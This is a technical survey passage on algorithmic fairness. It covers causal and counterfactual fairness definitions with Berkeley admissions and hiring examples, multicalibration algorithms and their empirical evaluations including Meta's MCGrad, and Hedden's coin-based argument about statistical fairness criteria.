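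The best score that satisfies equalized odds is R − G in both scenarios. In Scenario I, subtracting G removes group membership from the score and leaves financial activity. But in Scenario II, it subtracts group membership from income, which makes the lender treat people with the same income differently according to their group. Even someone with access to all the features couldn't tell which scenario is true without also knowing what the features meant or what caused them.

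### Causal graphs and the Berkeley case

A causal graph draws an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Researchers often introduce the idea with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. When Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined each department separately, they found no significant difference. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

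The usual graph for this case has three arrows: from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex directly to admission. The overall gap in admission rates combines the direct route with the route through the department. If the graph is complete, comparing men and women within each department isolates the direct route. Bickel's team made this comparison and found no evidence of discrimination by the admissions committees.

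The statistician William Kruskal objected that something else might affect both the choice of department and the admission decision. Suppose preparation affects both, and the women who apply to one department are mostly well prepared, while the men are more mixed. Of 100 male applicants, 50 are well prepared, and the department admits 40 of these and 10 of the others. Of 100 female applicants, 75 are well prepared, and the department admits 45 of these and 5 of the others. Both admission rates are 50%, but a well-prepared man has an 80% chance of admission and a well-prepared woman only 60%.

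Bhadane and colleagues tested whether the Berkeley data are compatible with sex having no direct effect on admission when such a hidden cause may exist. For each department, they calculated the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, did the same for women, and kept the larger share. They repeated this for rejections. If sex has no direct effect, the two shares they kept can't sum to more than 1, because each applicant would get the same decision from the department whatever their sex.

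The data from the six largest departments passed the test easily. However, passing shows only that the data can be explained without discrimination. A department that attracts at most half of the men and at most half of the women would pass even if it admitted every man and rejected every woman. Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the available data leave the fairness of the admissions "undecidable".

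### Counterfactual and path-specific fairness

In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues define fairness by comparing each person with a version of the same person from another group. Their definition needs a full causal model: a graph, an equation for each variable, and background factors U that the sensitive attribute doesn't cause. Let G be the sensitive attribute, X a person's other features and Ŷ the model's output. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every person with G = *g* and X = *x*,

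P(Ŷ[G←*g*] = *y* | X = *x*, G = *g*) = P(Ŷ[G←*g*′] = *y* | X = *x*, G = *g*)

for every output *y* and every other possible value *g*′. Here Ŷ[G←*g*′] is the output if the person's attribute had been *g*′ and their background factors had stayed the same.

Suppose an employer ranks job applicants by years of experience, E. Let G be 1 for women and 0 for men, and suppose that caring for family costs every woman exactly three years, so that E = U − 3G. We can check the ranking for a woman with five years of experience in three steps:

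1. Infer her background factors from what we observe. Since 5 = U − 3, U is 8.
2. Change her sex in the model, setting G to 0.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. As a man, she would have eight years of experience.

Her score would rise from 5 to 8, so the ranking is not counterfactually fair, even though the employer ignores sex. Ranking by E + 3G gives her 8 in both worlds and is fair. Fairness here requires the employer to take sex into account, which employment law may forbid. Kusner and colleagues also prove that any model is counterfactually fair if its inputs are only things the sensitive attribute doesn't affect, such as U.

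The comparison is made person by person because an average could hide effects that cancel out. If being female lowered half of the women's scores and raised the other half by the same amount, the average effect would be zero.

In their original form, these conditions treat every route from the attribute to the decision as unfair. Berkeley would fail because sex affected which departments people chose. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) instead lets the user decide which routes are unfair and requires the decision to stay the same when the attribute changes along those routes only. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write the condition as

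E[D(Π, *g*′) | W] = E[D | W] for every *g*′,

where D is the decision and Π is the set of unfair routes. D(Π, *g*′) is the decision when the attribute takes the value *g*′ along the routes in Π and keeps its actual value along all others. W is the set of features within which the two averages must match. If Π contains every route and W contains all the features, this becomes counterfactual fairness.

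Suppose the employer also gives two points for a technical course, T, so that the score is E + 3G + 2T. The woman in the example didn't take the course but, according to the causal model, would have taken it as a man. Her score is 8 but would be 10 if she were a man, so the ranking isn't counterfactually fair. But the employer may regard the course as an applicant's own choice. The unfair routes are then the direct one from sex to the score and the one through experience. If her sex is changed along only these routes, she has eight years of experience and still no course, so her score stays at 8. The ranking is fair under this definition, though men may still be selected at a higher rate.

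Deciding which causal routes are fair is a moral judgment. Kusner and colleagues accept the Berkeley admissions gap if applicants controlled their choice of department, but someone who thinks schools steered women away from certain subjects could reject the route through department choice as well.

Kusner and colleagues also tried counterfactual fairness on 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance test scores and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex affect all of these. One of their fair models estimated each student's underlying knowledge and had a typical prediction error of 0.929. The other used only the part of the test scores and grades that race and sex didn't predict, and its error was 0.918. The error was 0.873 for a model that used all the variables and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex.

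### What the causal definitions require

These results depend on the causal model being right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable couldn't confirm all the model's equations, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. They call the untestable parts conjectures. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), which uses counterfactuals to look for discrimination, warns that a biased causal model will produce biased counterfactuals.

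It is also unclear what it means to change someone's race or sex. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court rates as high risk. A white Bob might have been born to white parents, or his parents might also have been born to white parents. He might have grown up in the same neighbourhood or a different one. Each version could have a different record and receive a different rating.

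Some statisticians conclude that race can't be a cause because nobody can manipulate it. Kusner and colleagues consider this view counterproductive. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, some of which can be made separately. For example, researchers can change the name on a job application, which changes the race an employer perceives. This experiment measures how perceived race affects the employer's decision, but not how race affected the applicant's schooling or experience.

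Even when researchers agree on the causal graph and on what race means, some quantities cannot be determined, because nobody observes the same person in both the actual and the counterfactual world. Estimation adds further error. In *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, Kher, V and colleagues (2025) generate counterfactuals with neural networks and note that, because of estimation error, they cannot guarantee that these match the causal graph.

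### Policies that everyone might want to replace

Nilforoshan and colleagues asked what happens when decision makers follow causal definitions of fairness. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with limited places. One racial group had fewer educational opportunities, and so was less prepared and had lower test scores on average. The college saw only race and test scores. The researchers considered everyone who values graduates and either values diversity or is neutral about it, however they weigh the two.

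Under each of the five causal definitions they compared, even the best policy that met the definition produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than some other policy with the same number of places. Everyone whose preferences they considered would therefore prefer the alternative. They proved that, given mild conditions, this holds for almost every possible population under four of the definitions. The fifth, counterfactual predictive parity, requires rejected applicants in each group to be equally likely to have graduated if admitted. It can sometimes avoid the problem, but not in common cases like this one.

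Counterfactual equalized odds, for example, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who wouldn't. Policies that can't be improved on set an admission threshold for each group. With two groups, equalizing the first pair of rates means that one threshold determines the other. The number of places then fixes both, so the second pair of rates will be equal only by coincidence.

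In the simulation, counterfactual fairness required the college to admit everyone with the same probability. Consider the applicants with the highest chance of admission. Their chance must equal the average chance of their counterfactual versions in the other group, who could have any test score. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it has the maximum, so every member of the other group must also have that highest chance. Repeating the argument from that group shows that everyone else must have it too.

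This depends on how race affects test scores. If changing race shifted every applicant's score by the same amount, the college could use thresholds that differ by that amount, just as the employer above could rank by E + 3G. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the result for causal fairness isn't a reason to prefer output statistics. The causal result also applies only to people who judge a policy by its graduates and its diversity. Someone who thinks race shouldn't influence admission at all might accept a policy that does worse on both.

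Some later work accepts the finding and changes the criterion. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) compares each group's graduation rate under a policy with what the rate would be if the college didn't exist. Many policies that nobody could improve on satisfy its "no-worse-off" criterion perfectly. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) looks for unfairness in the decision maker's goal instead of constraining the decisions.

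Another possible response is to apply counterfactual fairness to predictions rather than decisions. Silva (2024) argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that predictions and decisions are different. A college can start from a fair prediction of each applicant's grades and then consider other aims, such as a minimum intake of students from poorer backgrounds. This gives the college more freedom, but a fair prediction no longer guarantees a fair decision.

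### Causal reasons for choosing a statistic

Causal definitions and output statistics sometimes coincide. Anthis and Veitch show that the matching statistic depends on how bias entered the data.

- *Measurement error.* Suppose police bias makes a crime by a member of one group more likely to lead to prosecution, although race doesn't affect who commits crimes. A model is then counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies demographic parity.
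- *Selection on the label.* Suppose a medical dataset contains only people who had laboratory tests, and both wealthy people and people with the disease are more likely to have them. Counterfactual fairness then matches equalized odds.
- *Selection on the features.* Suppose a bank has records only for its own customers, and both people's finances and their group affect whether they become customers. Counterfactual fairness then matches equal precision together with equal false omission rates, which Anthis and Veitch call calibration.

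In each case, a counterfactually fair model uses only information that the group doesn't affect. With measurement error, this information is unrelated to the group, so the model's outputs are too. Selection creates a link between the information and the group. When selection depends on the label, that link exists only through the label, so it disappears among people with the same label and the model satisfies equalized odds.

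Anthis and Veitch tested this by adding an artificial sensitive attribute to the Adult dataset and introducing each type of bias. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, between groups for a counterfactually fair model.

| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.05 | 9.1 | 82 |
| Selection on the label | 13 | 0.2 | 22 |
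| Selection on the features | 14 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

Only the matching statistic was close to parity in each row. With measurement error, the fair model was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%). This resembles ABCFair's result on school data.

These links could give users a better reason than habit for choosing a statistic. They support the published guides' advice to compare selection rates when the labels are unreliable, but only for one kind of unreliability. They also rest on the strong assumptions that causal effects do not happen to cancel out, that nothing affects both the sensitive attribute and the other variables, and that the attribute does not affect the true label. The last assumption fails whenever discrimination has real consequences, for example if it lowers people's incomes and so their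 ability to repay loans. Real data may also contain several kinds of bias at once. The experiment avoided both problems by using an artificial attribute.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are nearly equivalent, so users can avoid building a causal model.

Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if people's background factors are independent of their group, as they are in most causal models in this literature. A counterfactually fair output doesn't change when a person's group changes, so it depends only on those factors. Its distribution is therefore the same in every group.

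The second half is the converse. It starts with any model that satisfies demographic parity and uses that model's output as the background factor, which is independent of the group by definition. A second model then returns this factor as its output. Changing someone's group leaves the factor unchanged, so the second model is counterfactually fair, and its outputs are identical to the first model's.

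Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, accepts the first half for the basic definition and this kind of causal model. He rejects the second half because a background factor is supposed to be a real cause of people's features, and calling a model's output a background factor doesn't make it one.

He supports this with a counterexample, which we can apply to a hiring test. Suppose scores are normally distributed among both women and men, and an employer ranks applicants by how many standard deviations they are above the average for their sex. The rankings satisfy demographic parity exactly. Suppose one applicant is a woman who scored 1.5 standard deviations above the women's average. How she would have ranked as a man depends on the correlation ρ between the scores that the same person would get as a woman and as a man. If ρ is 1, she would also be 1.5 standard deviations above the men's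 average, and the ranking is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.5, her expected score would be only 0.75 standard deviations above the men's average, and the ranking is not counterfactually fair. No data can reveal ρ, because nobody takes the test both as a woman and as a man.

The two papers disagree less about the mathematics than their titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter concede that demographic parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed. The second half of their argument works because they choose the model to suit the output. Silva's position is stronger for anyone who wants to know how real people would have fared in another group, since a causal model that fits every possible answer can't be used to find out.

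Demographic parity is still useful as a test for counterfactual fairness. If background factors are independent of the group, a model that violates demographic parity can't be counterfactually fair in the basic sense, though satisfying it doesn't guarantee that the model is. A violation doesn't show whether a model meets path-specific fairness, which can permit unequal selection rates.

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness with two simple ones that enforce demographic parity. The simple algorithms did better in fairness, accuracy and speed on several datasets. But for one of the three existing algorithms, Rosenblatt and Witter used a model that only omitted the sensitive attributes, which Silva calls the opposite of the original method.

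### Benchmarks with and without a known answer

ABCFair leaves causal fairness to future work, and newer causal benchmarks show why it is hard to include. They mostly rely on artificial data generated from equations the researchers wrote, so the researchers can calculate each person's counterfactual exactly.

*FairPFN* (2025) presents a model that tries to remove the causal influence of sensitive attributes without asking the user for a causal graph. Its tests include artificial case studies, each with 100 datasets that vary in size, in noise and in how strongly the attribute affects the other variables. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) generates the causal models themselves at random, together with questions about them and the correct answers. It is a benchmark for causal machine learning in general, not only fairness. It can also test methods on questions that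 the data can't settle, which shows how the methods behave when their assumptions fail.

A method that succeeds on these tests can recover the right answer in worlds like the ones the researchers generated. The tests don't show whether a real labour market or court system resembles any of those worlds.

On real data without a known causal model, a benchmark can still measure accuracy and every output statistic. It can also measure counterfactual fairness under an assumed causal model, as Kusner and colleagues did for the law students, but the accuracy of the result depends on how accurate that model is. Repeating the measurement under several plausible causal models would at least show whether the ranking of methods changes with the model.

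## Multicalibration compared with output statistics

Defrance and colleagues also leave a comparison with multicalibration to future work. Multicalibration requires a model's scores to be right, on average, in every one of a large collection of overlapping groups. It needs no causal model and doesn't make groups equal on any statistic. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* because a score can be calibrated for a group as a whole and still be too low for the group's qualified members.

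### The definition

Let *x*(*i*) be person *i*'s score and *p*(*i*) the true probability that person *i* has a positive label. Nobody observes *p*(*i*), but in a large set of people its average is close to the share of positive labels. For a group S and a score *v*, let S(*v*) be the members of S who have that score. The score is α-calibrated on S if

|average of *p*(*i*) over S(*v*) − *v*| ≤ α for every *v*,

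leaving out at most a fraction α of the group. It is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is α-calibrated on every group in the collection.

Calibration within a few named groups is a much weaker requirement than multicalibration. In group B of the loan example, 20 of 100 applicants are qualified, so giving them all a score of 0.2 is calibrated within B, even though a bank with a threshold of 0.5 would reject them all. Suppose 25 of these applicants have held the same job for five years, and 16 of the 25 are qualified. If the collection of groups includes these 25, the score of 0.2 fails multicalibration, because 64% of them are qualified.

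Multiaccuracy is also weaker, because it covers the whole collection but only requires each group's average score to be right. Suppose everyone in a group of 100 has a 50% chance of repaying, and a model gives 50 of them a score of 1 and the other 50 a score of 0. The average is correct, so the model can be multiaccurate. It isn't multicalibrated, because only about half of the people with a score of 1 repay.

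The collection can't include every possible group, because the people a model misclassifies are themselves a group, and only a perfect model would pass the test for that group (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024, *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*). Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the collection to groups that are above a minimum size and that a simple rule can pick out from the data, such as a combination of four features or a small decision tree. The groups don't have to involve sensitive attributes.

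### How the algorithm works

The original algorithm corrects scores in small steps.

1. Start with an existing model's scores, or give everyone 0.5.
2. Divide the scores into intervals, for example of width 0.1.
3. For each group and interval, compare the average score with the share of positive labels. Skip the combination if it contains very few people.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of everyone in that group and interval, keeping scores between 0 and 1.
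5. Repeat until no group and interval needs correcting.

Suppose a bank has 400 applicants, 100 in each row of the table below, and everyone starts with a score of 0.5. The collection contains four groups (women, men, younger people and older people), and the tolerance is 0.05.

| Applicants | Chance of repaying | Starting score | After correcting by sex | After correcting by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
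| Younger women | 70% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Older women | 50% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Younger men | 50% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Older men | 30% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Of the 200 women, 60% repay, so the algorithm raises their scores by 0.1. It lowers the men's scores by 0.1 because 40% of them repay. It then checks the younger people who now score 0.6, all of whom are women. Because 70% of them repay, it raises their scores again. The first correction had made the older women's scores less accurate, and the correction by age reverses that error. This is why the algorithm has to keep checking groups it has already corrected.

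The process can't go on forever, because every correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. If a group and interval contain *m* people whose scores are too low by δ on average, adding δ to each score reduces the sum of squared errors by

Σ(*p* − *x*)² − Σ(*p* − *x* − δ)² = 2δ·*m*δ − *m*δ² = *m*δ².

In the example, the sum starts at 8, because the younger women and the older men each contribute 100 × 0.2². Each of the two corrections by sex removes 200 × 0.1², or 2, and each of the four corrections by age removes 1, so the sum ends at zero. In general, the algorithm ignores small gaps and very small sets of people, so each correction removes at least a fixed amount from a sum that can't fall below zero. If the intervals have width λ and the smallest group makes up a share γ of the population, the number of corrections is at most proportional to 1/(α³λγ). This limit doesn't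 depend on the number of groups.

To score new applicants, the developer needs a record of the corrections. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes saving them in a list and applying them in order to each new score.

Finding a group whose scores need correcting can take much longer than correcting them. The simplest search checks every group in turn, which is impractical when there are millions of combinations of features. An alternative is to train a simple model to predict the current score's errors. If it does better than chance, its predictions reveal a pattern to correct. Kearns and colleagues use a similar search, which they call auditing, to check for parity across many subgroups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, multicalibration is as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution.

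### What changes for each statistic

Suppose the bank in the example approves everyone who scores at least 0.5. Before the corrections, it approves all 400 applicants. Afterwards, it rejects the older men.

| Statistic | Women, before | Men, before | Women, after | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 41.7% |
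| Precision | 60% | 40% | 60% | 50% |

The starting score satisfied demographic parity and equalized odds only because it gave the bank no information. The corrected score is more accurate but satisfies neither. It also fails predictive parity, because many of the approved women score 0.7, while all the approved men score 0.5. Multicalibration makes each score mean the same thing in every group, but precision also depends on how many people in each group have each score.

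Soft scores can't satisfy both multicalibration and demographic parity when base rates differ by much more than the tolerance. Under α-calibration, each group's average score is within 2α of its base rate. With base rates of 60% and 40% and a tolerance of 0.01, the average scores must differ by at least 16 percentage points. Multicalibration therefore can't serve a university that wants equal selection rates to make up for unequal schooling.

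Multicalibration is also a poor choice for an employer whose managers have underrated women. A score multicalibrated on the managers' ratings will accurately reproduce the underrating in every subgroup. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that their method addresses discrimination that arises while a model learns from data, not discrimination already in the data.

They defend unequal error rates with a weather example. For each of ten days, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts were as good as anyone could expect, but the forecast chance of rain on A's two dry days was 80%, compared with 20% on B's eight. The gap arises because nobody could tell in advance which days would be dry. By the identity from Elzayn and Goldin, more accurate prediction reduces this kind of imbalance when scores are calibrated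 within each group.

A model that predicted the true probabilities would be multicalibrated on every collection of groups, but it would violate demographic parity whenever base rates differ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that, for any set of models, some multicalibrated score has a mean squared error less than 6α above that of the best model in the set. According to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), correcting an existing model to make it multicalibrated only lowers its squared error, but makes the model more complex. These results assume enough data to estimate the corrections well, and experiments have found a loss of accuracy when data are limited.

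### Choosing the statistic after training

A user who needs parity can still start with a multicalibrated score. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows how to turn such a score into decisions that meet a parity constraint chosen later. The constraint can apply to selection rates, false positive rates, false negative rates or overall error rates, with whatever tolerance the user wants. This step needs no new labels, because the user can estimate from the scores how many people in each group are positive.

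If the bank wants equal selection rates, it can use the corrected scores to approve the younger women and the younger men, who make up half of each sex. If it later prefers equal opportunity, it can calculate that this policy approves 70 of the 120 women who would repay (58%) and 50 of the 80 men who would (62.5%). Approving ten older women at random would add about five who repay and raise the women's rate to about 62.5%. The bank doesn't have to retrain anything. In this example, parity doesn't reduce accuracy either, but only because the bank adjusts its decisions among people with a 50% chance of repaying.

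Training a model for one statistic from the start can remove information that the bank would need for this switch. If the model had learned to give women and men similar scores, the bank couldn't recover the difference in their chances of repaying.

Globus-Harris and colleagues also handle overlapping groups efficiently. Setting a separate threshold for every combination of ten yes-or-no attributes would take up to 1,024 thresholds. They need only one number, λ(*g*), for each group *g*. For equal selection rates, a person's threshold works out as

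threshold = ½ + ½ × the sum over all groups of λ(*g*) × (*member*(*g*) − *w*(*g*)),

where *member*(*g*) is 1 if the person belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and *w*(*g*) is the group's share of the population. A positive λ(*g*) makes approval harder for the group's members, and a negative one makes it easier.

The guarantee that the result is nearly optimal has demanding conditions:

- The score must be multicalibrated on the groups in the parity constraint. The user can therefore choose the statistic after training, but the developer has to include the groups beforehand.
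- It must also be multicalibrated on the sets of people whom each competing model would approve, and on the overlaps between these sets and the groups. When the groups overlap, the score needs a further form of calibration that involves the thresholds above.
- The bank must know each applicant's groups when it decides, and the law must allow it to use them. US law forbids this for race in consumer lending.
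- The tolerance has to be tiny. For false positive rates, the proof allows an error rate up to 5α + 4√α above that of the best fair model in the comparison. With α = 0.01 this is 45 percentage points, too loose to be useful. With α = 0.0001 it is about 4 points.

The method may work much better than the proof guarantees. Globus-Harris and colleagues tried it on census data from Pennsylvania, with overlapping groups defined by sex and race. They limited the gap in false positive rates, weighted by group size, to 0.01. The largest gap was 0.0098, and the error rate was 19.9%. But they hadn't multicalibrated the model they started with, so the experiment tests the thresholds and not the benefit of multicalibration. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) provides better evidence that calibration helps. Its post-processing produced fairer classifiers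 from calibrated scores than from uncalibrated ones.

Postponing the choice is an idea that extends beyond fairness. An omnipredictor is a score that each user can adapt to their own goal and costs, with results about as good as the best model for that goal in a given class. One lender might approve anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, while another, which loses more from each default, might require 82%. *calibration for everyone and every decision maybe* (2024) explains that this is useful because developers often don't know what costs later users will face. Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues proved that multicalibrated scores are omnipredictors for a broad class of goals. Lunjia Hu and colleagues extended the result to goals with constraints such as parity. Their version covers more goals and constraints than Globus-Harris and colleagues' method, but it requires splitting overlapping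 groups into every possible combination.

### When correction helps in practice

Hansen and colleagues tested whether multicalibration algorithms improve on ordinary training. They ran the algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets and 1,700 times on image and text datasets, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset. Their main measure was the calibration error of the worst group, which is roughly the average distance between the group's scores and its actual rates. They also tried standard recalibration methods that ignore groups, such as isotonic regression, which adjusts scores to match observed rates without changing their order.

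The table shows the worst group's error in four of their tests. The models predict the use of medical care in the first two tests, whether an online comment is toxic in the third, and whether a product review is positive in the fourth.

| Model and data | Ordinary training | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, medical care | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
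| Neural network, medical care | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| DistilBERT, comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

Models that were already well calibrated overall, such as neural networks and logistic regression, gained little on most of the tabular datasets. The exception was a dataset of mortgage applications, where the worst group's error fell by 0.03 to 0.07. That drop fits poorly with Hansen and colleagues' summary that the algorithms don't help neural networks on tabular data. Poorly calibrated models gained more, though isotonic regression often did nearly as well with much less computation.

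A score can have a low calibration error without being useful. On the medical data, the original algorithm gave the same results for all six types of model, including an accuracy of 83.5%. About 17% of people in this dataset have a positive label, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right about 83% of the time. The identical results suggest that the selected settings used all the training data for corrections and left none for training the underlying models.

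The need to divide the data also explains why multicalibration can reduce accuracy in practice. On the mortgage data, neural networks had the lowest worst-group calibration error when Hansen and colleagues reserved 40% of the training data for corrections, but the highest accuracy when they reserved 10%. Reserving 40% instead of 10% reduced accuracy by about 2%. Using the same data for training and corrections sometimes worked, but on a credit dataset it often increased the worst group's calibration error by 0.05 to 0.1.

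The algorithms helped more on images and text, where the original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six tests. The error fell most, from 0.07 to 0.02, for a model that detects cancer in images of lymph nodes. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six tests. Since it has no settings to tune, Hansen and colleagues recommend trying it first and checking whether the worst group's error is already acceptable.

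### Use at Meta and with language models

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer algorithm that Meta uses on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. Users list features such as age and country, and the algorithm trains decision trees on those features and the model's current score to correct the model's errors. The trees find the groups, which can be as specific as younger women with scores above 0.6. The algorithm repeats this with the corrected scores until performance on separate data stops improving.

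On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56% across a very large set of automatically generated groups. Isotonic regression reduced it by 10% and the original algorithm by 1%. MCGrad's advantage was smaller on a short list of named groups, where it reduced the error by 54% and the next-best method, which had direct access to the list, reduced it by 51%.

Tax and colleagues also found that MCGrad did significantly better than a standard recalibration method on 24 of 27 live models at Meta. On another platform, it improved the overall calibration of 86% of 120 models. They conclude that isotonic regression is not a substitute for multicalibration and that better multicalibration need not reduce performance, contrary to Hansen and colleagues.

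The two studies are hard to compare. Tax and colleagues' public tests start from logistic regression, a simple model that is easy to improve by adding decision trees, and they use a different measure of error and many more groups. The results on live models are better evidence that the method is practical, since those 27 models were already boosted trees. They show that a company can use multicalibration on a large scale with little overhead. But the reported results cover predictive performance and overall calibration, not calibration within demographic groups, so they don't show how much fairer the models became.

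There is less evidence about language models. The largest models that Hansen and colleagues tested had about 90 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Tax and colleagues didn't test text. In 2024, Gianluca Detommaso and colleagues used multicalibration to make language models' confidence in their answers more reliable, but according to Hansen and colleagues, they didn't report results for protected groups.

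Recent research also treats multicalibration as a general tool. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) lists uses such as keeping predictions reliable when the population changes and combining information from several sources. It also identifies a remaining practical problem with post-processing algorithms, which repeatedly round scores to a limited set of values. With intervals 0.1 wide, for instance, applicants with a 61% and a 69% chance of repaying can receive the same score.

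### Small groups and the choice of collection

Multicalibration needs more data per group than parity on a single statistic, because it checks each group at every score level. Hansen and colleagues included only groups with more than 0.5% of a dataset. In the medical dataset of about 11,000 records, such a group could have as few as 56 people. Split evenly across ten score intervals, the group would have five or six people in each. If half of the people in an interval are positive, the standard error of the measured positive rate is about 21 percentage points, so an algorithm that corrected every gap would mostly be fitting noise.

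Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' analysis indicates how quickly the need for data grows. The number of labelled examples that guarantees multicalibration is proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5).

Going from 1,000 groups to a million only doubles the amount of data required, whereas halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8 and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. These are worst-case figures, but based on them, a developer with limited data should probably exclude small groups or loosen the tolerance before shortening a long list of large groups.

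Even a large collection of groups can omit one that matters. As with parity, checking race and sex separately can miss errors in their combinations. If the four combinations are equally large, and all Black men and white women repay but no one else does, a score of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated for each race and each sex. The algorithm will not correct that score unless the collection includes the combinations.

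Tax and colleagues found that many engineers at Meta struggled to define relevant groups and had no guidelines for doing so. Listing features instead is easier, but the engineers still have to decide which features to list. If a dataset doesn't record disability, no algorithm can check whether its scores are right for disabled people unless other features identify them.

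## Whether an unequal statistic shows unfairness

If fairness means parity, any model whose statistics differ between groups is unfair. The weather forecaster example used to defend multicalibration gives one reason to doubt this, since the forecasts misled city A more often without being unfair to anyone. Philosophers have tested the same implication using examples with coins.

### Coins and rooms

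In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines people who are each randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to room A or room B. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its chance of landing heads. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score, predicts heads if the score is above 0.5, and ignores the room.

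Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, half the people in each room get heads, so the rooms have equal base rates but differ on the other statistics.

| Statistic | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
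| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Precision | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| False omission rate | 1/8 = 12.5% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Accuracy | 16/20 = 80% | 12/20 = 60% |
| False negatives per false positive | 1/3 | 4/4 = 1 |

Hedden considers eleven criteria, including most of these and the average scores of people with the same outcome. Only calibration within groups holds. His argument has three premises:

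1. If fairness requires a statistic to be equal, every perfectly fair algorithm makes it equal.
2. The coin-reading algorithm is perfectly fair.
3. It fails ten of the eleven criteria.

It follows that fairness requires none of those ten.

The second premise is doubtful. Hedden uses "unfairness" to mean treating people worse because of their group. The algorithm uses only the label, which is the relevant information and has nothing to do with the room, and no other algorithm could predict better. The impossibility theorems don't explain the unequal error rates, because the base rates are equal. Nobody can predict room B's coins with more than 60% accuracy, so equalizing the error rates would require cutting accuracy in room A from 80% to 60%, with no benefit to room B.

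If 40 people with these coins were split at random into two rooms of 20, the probability of exactly this arrangement would be about 1 in 138 billion. Hedden only needs the arrangement to be possible, because one counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary. He accepts that real groups differ from rooms. Race and gender affect people's circumstances and behaviour, and groups with equal base rates probably have similar spreads of risk. He also allows that a gap may be some evidence of unfairness.

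In a second version, without coins, he starts with any well-calibrated algorithm, such as one that predicts loan defaults, and assigns the borrowers to rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but the algorithm hasn't treated anyone unfairly because of their room.

### Replies to the argument

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the example but deny that it shows much about machine learning. We can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times. A court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so COMPAS estimates the risk from what similar defendants did. Viganò and colleagues argue that judging people by the behaviour of others is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. A car insurer respects this claim if it sets a driver's premium from that driver's own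 record, but not if it uses the accidents of other people of the same age.

The usual justification is that the predictions do enough good overall. Viganò and colleagues suggest that the harm from wrong predictions may also have to be proportionate across groups. Equalized odds could be what makes it proportionate. If so, parity would be necessary for most predictions about people, though not for predictions about coins.

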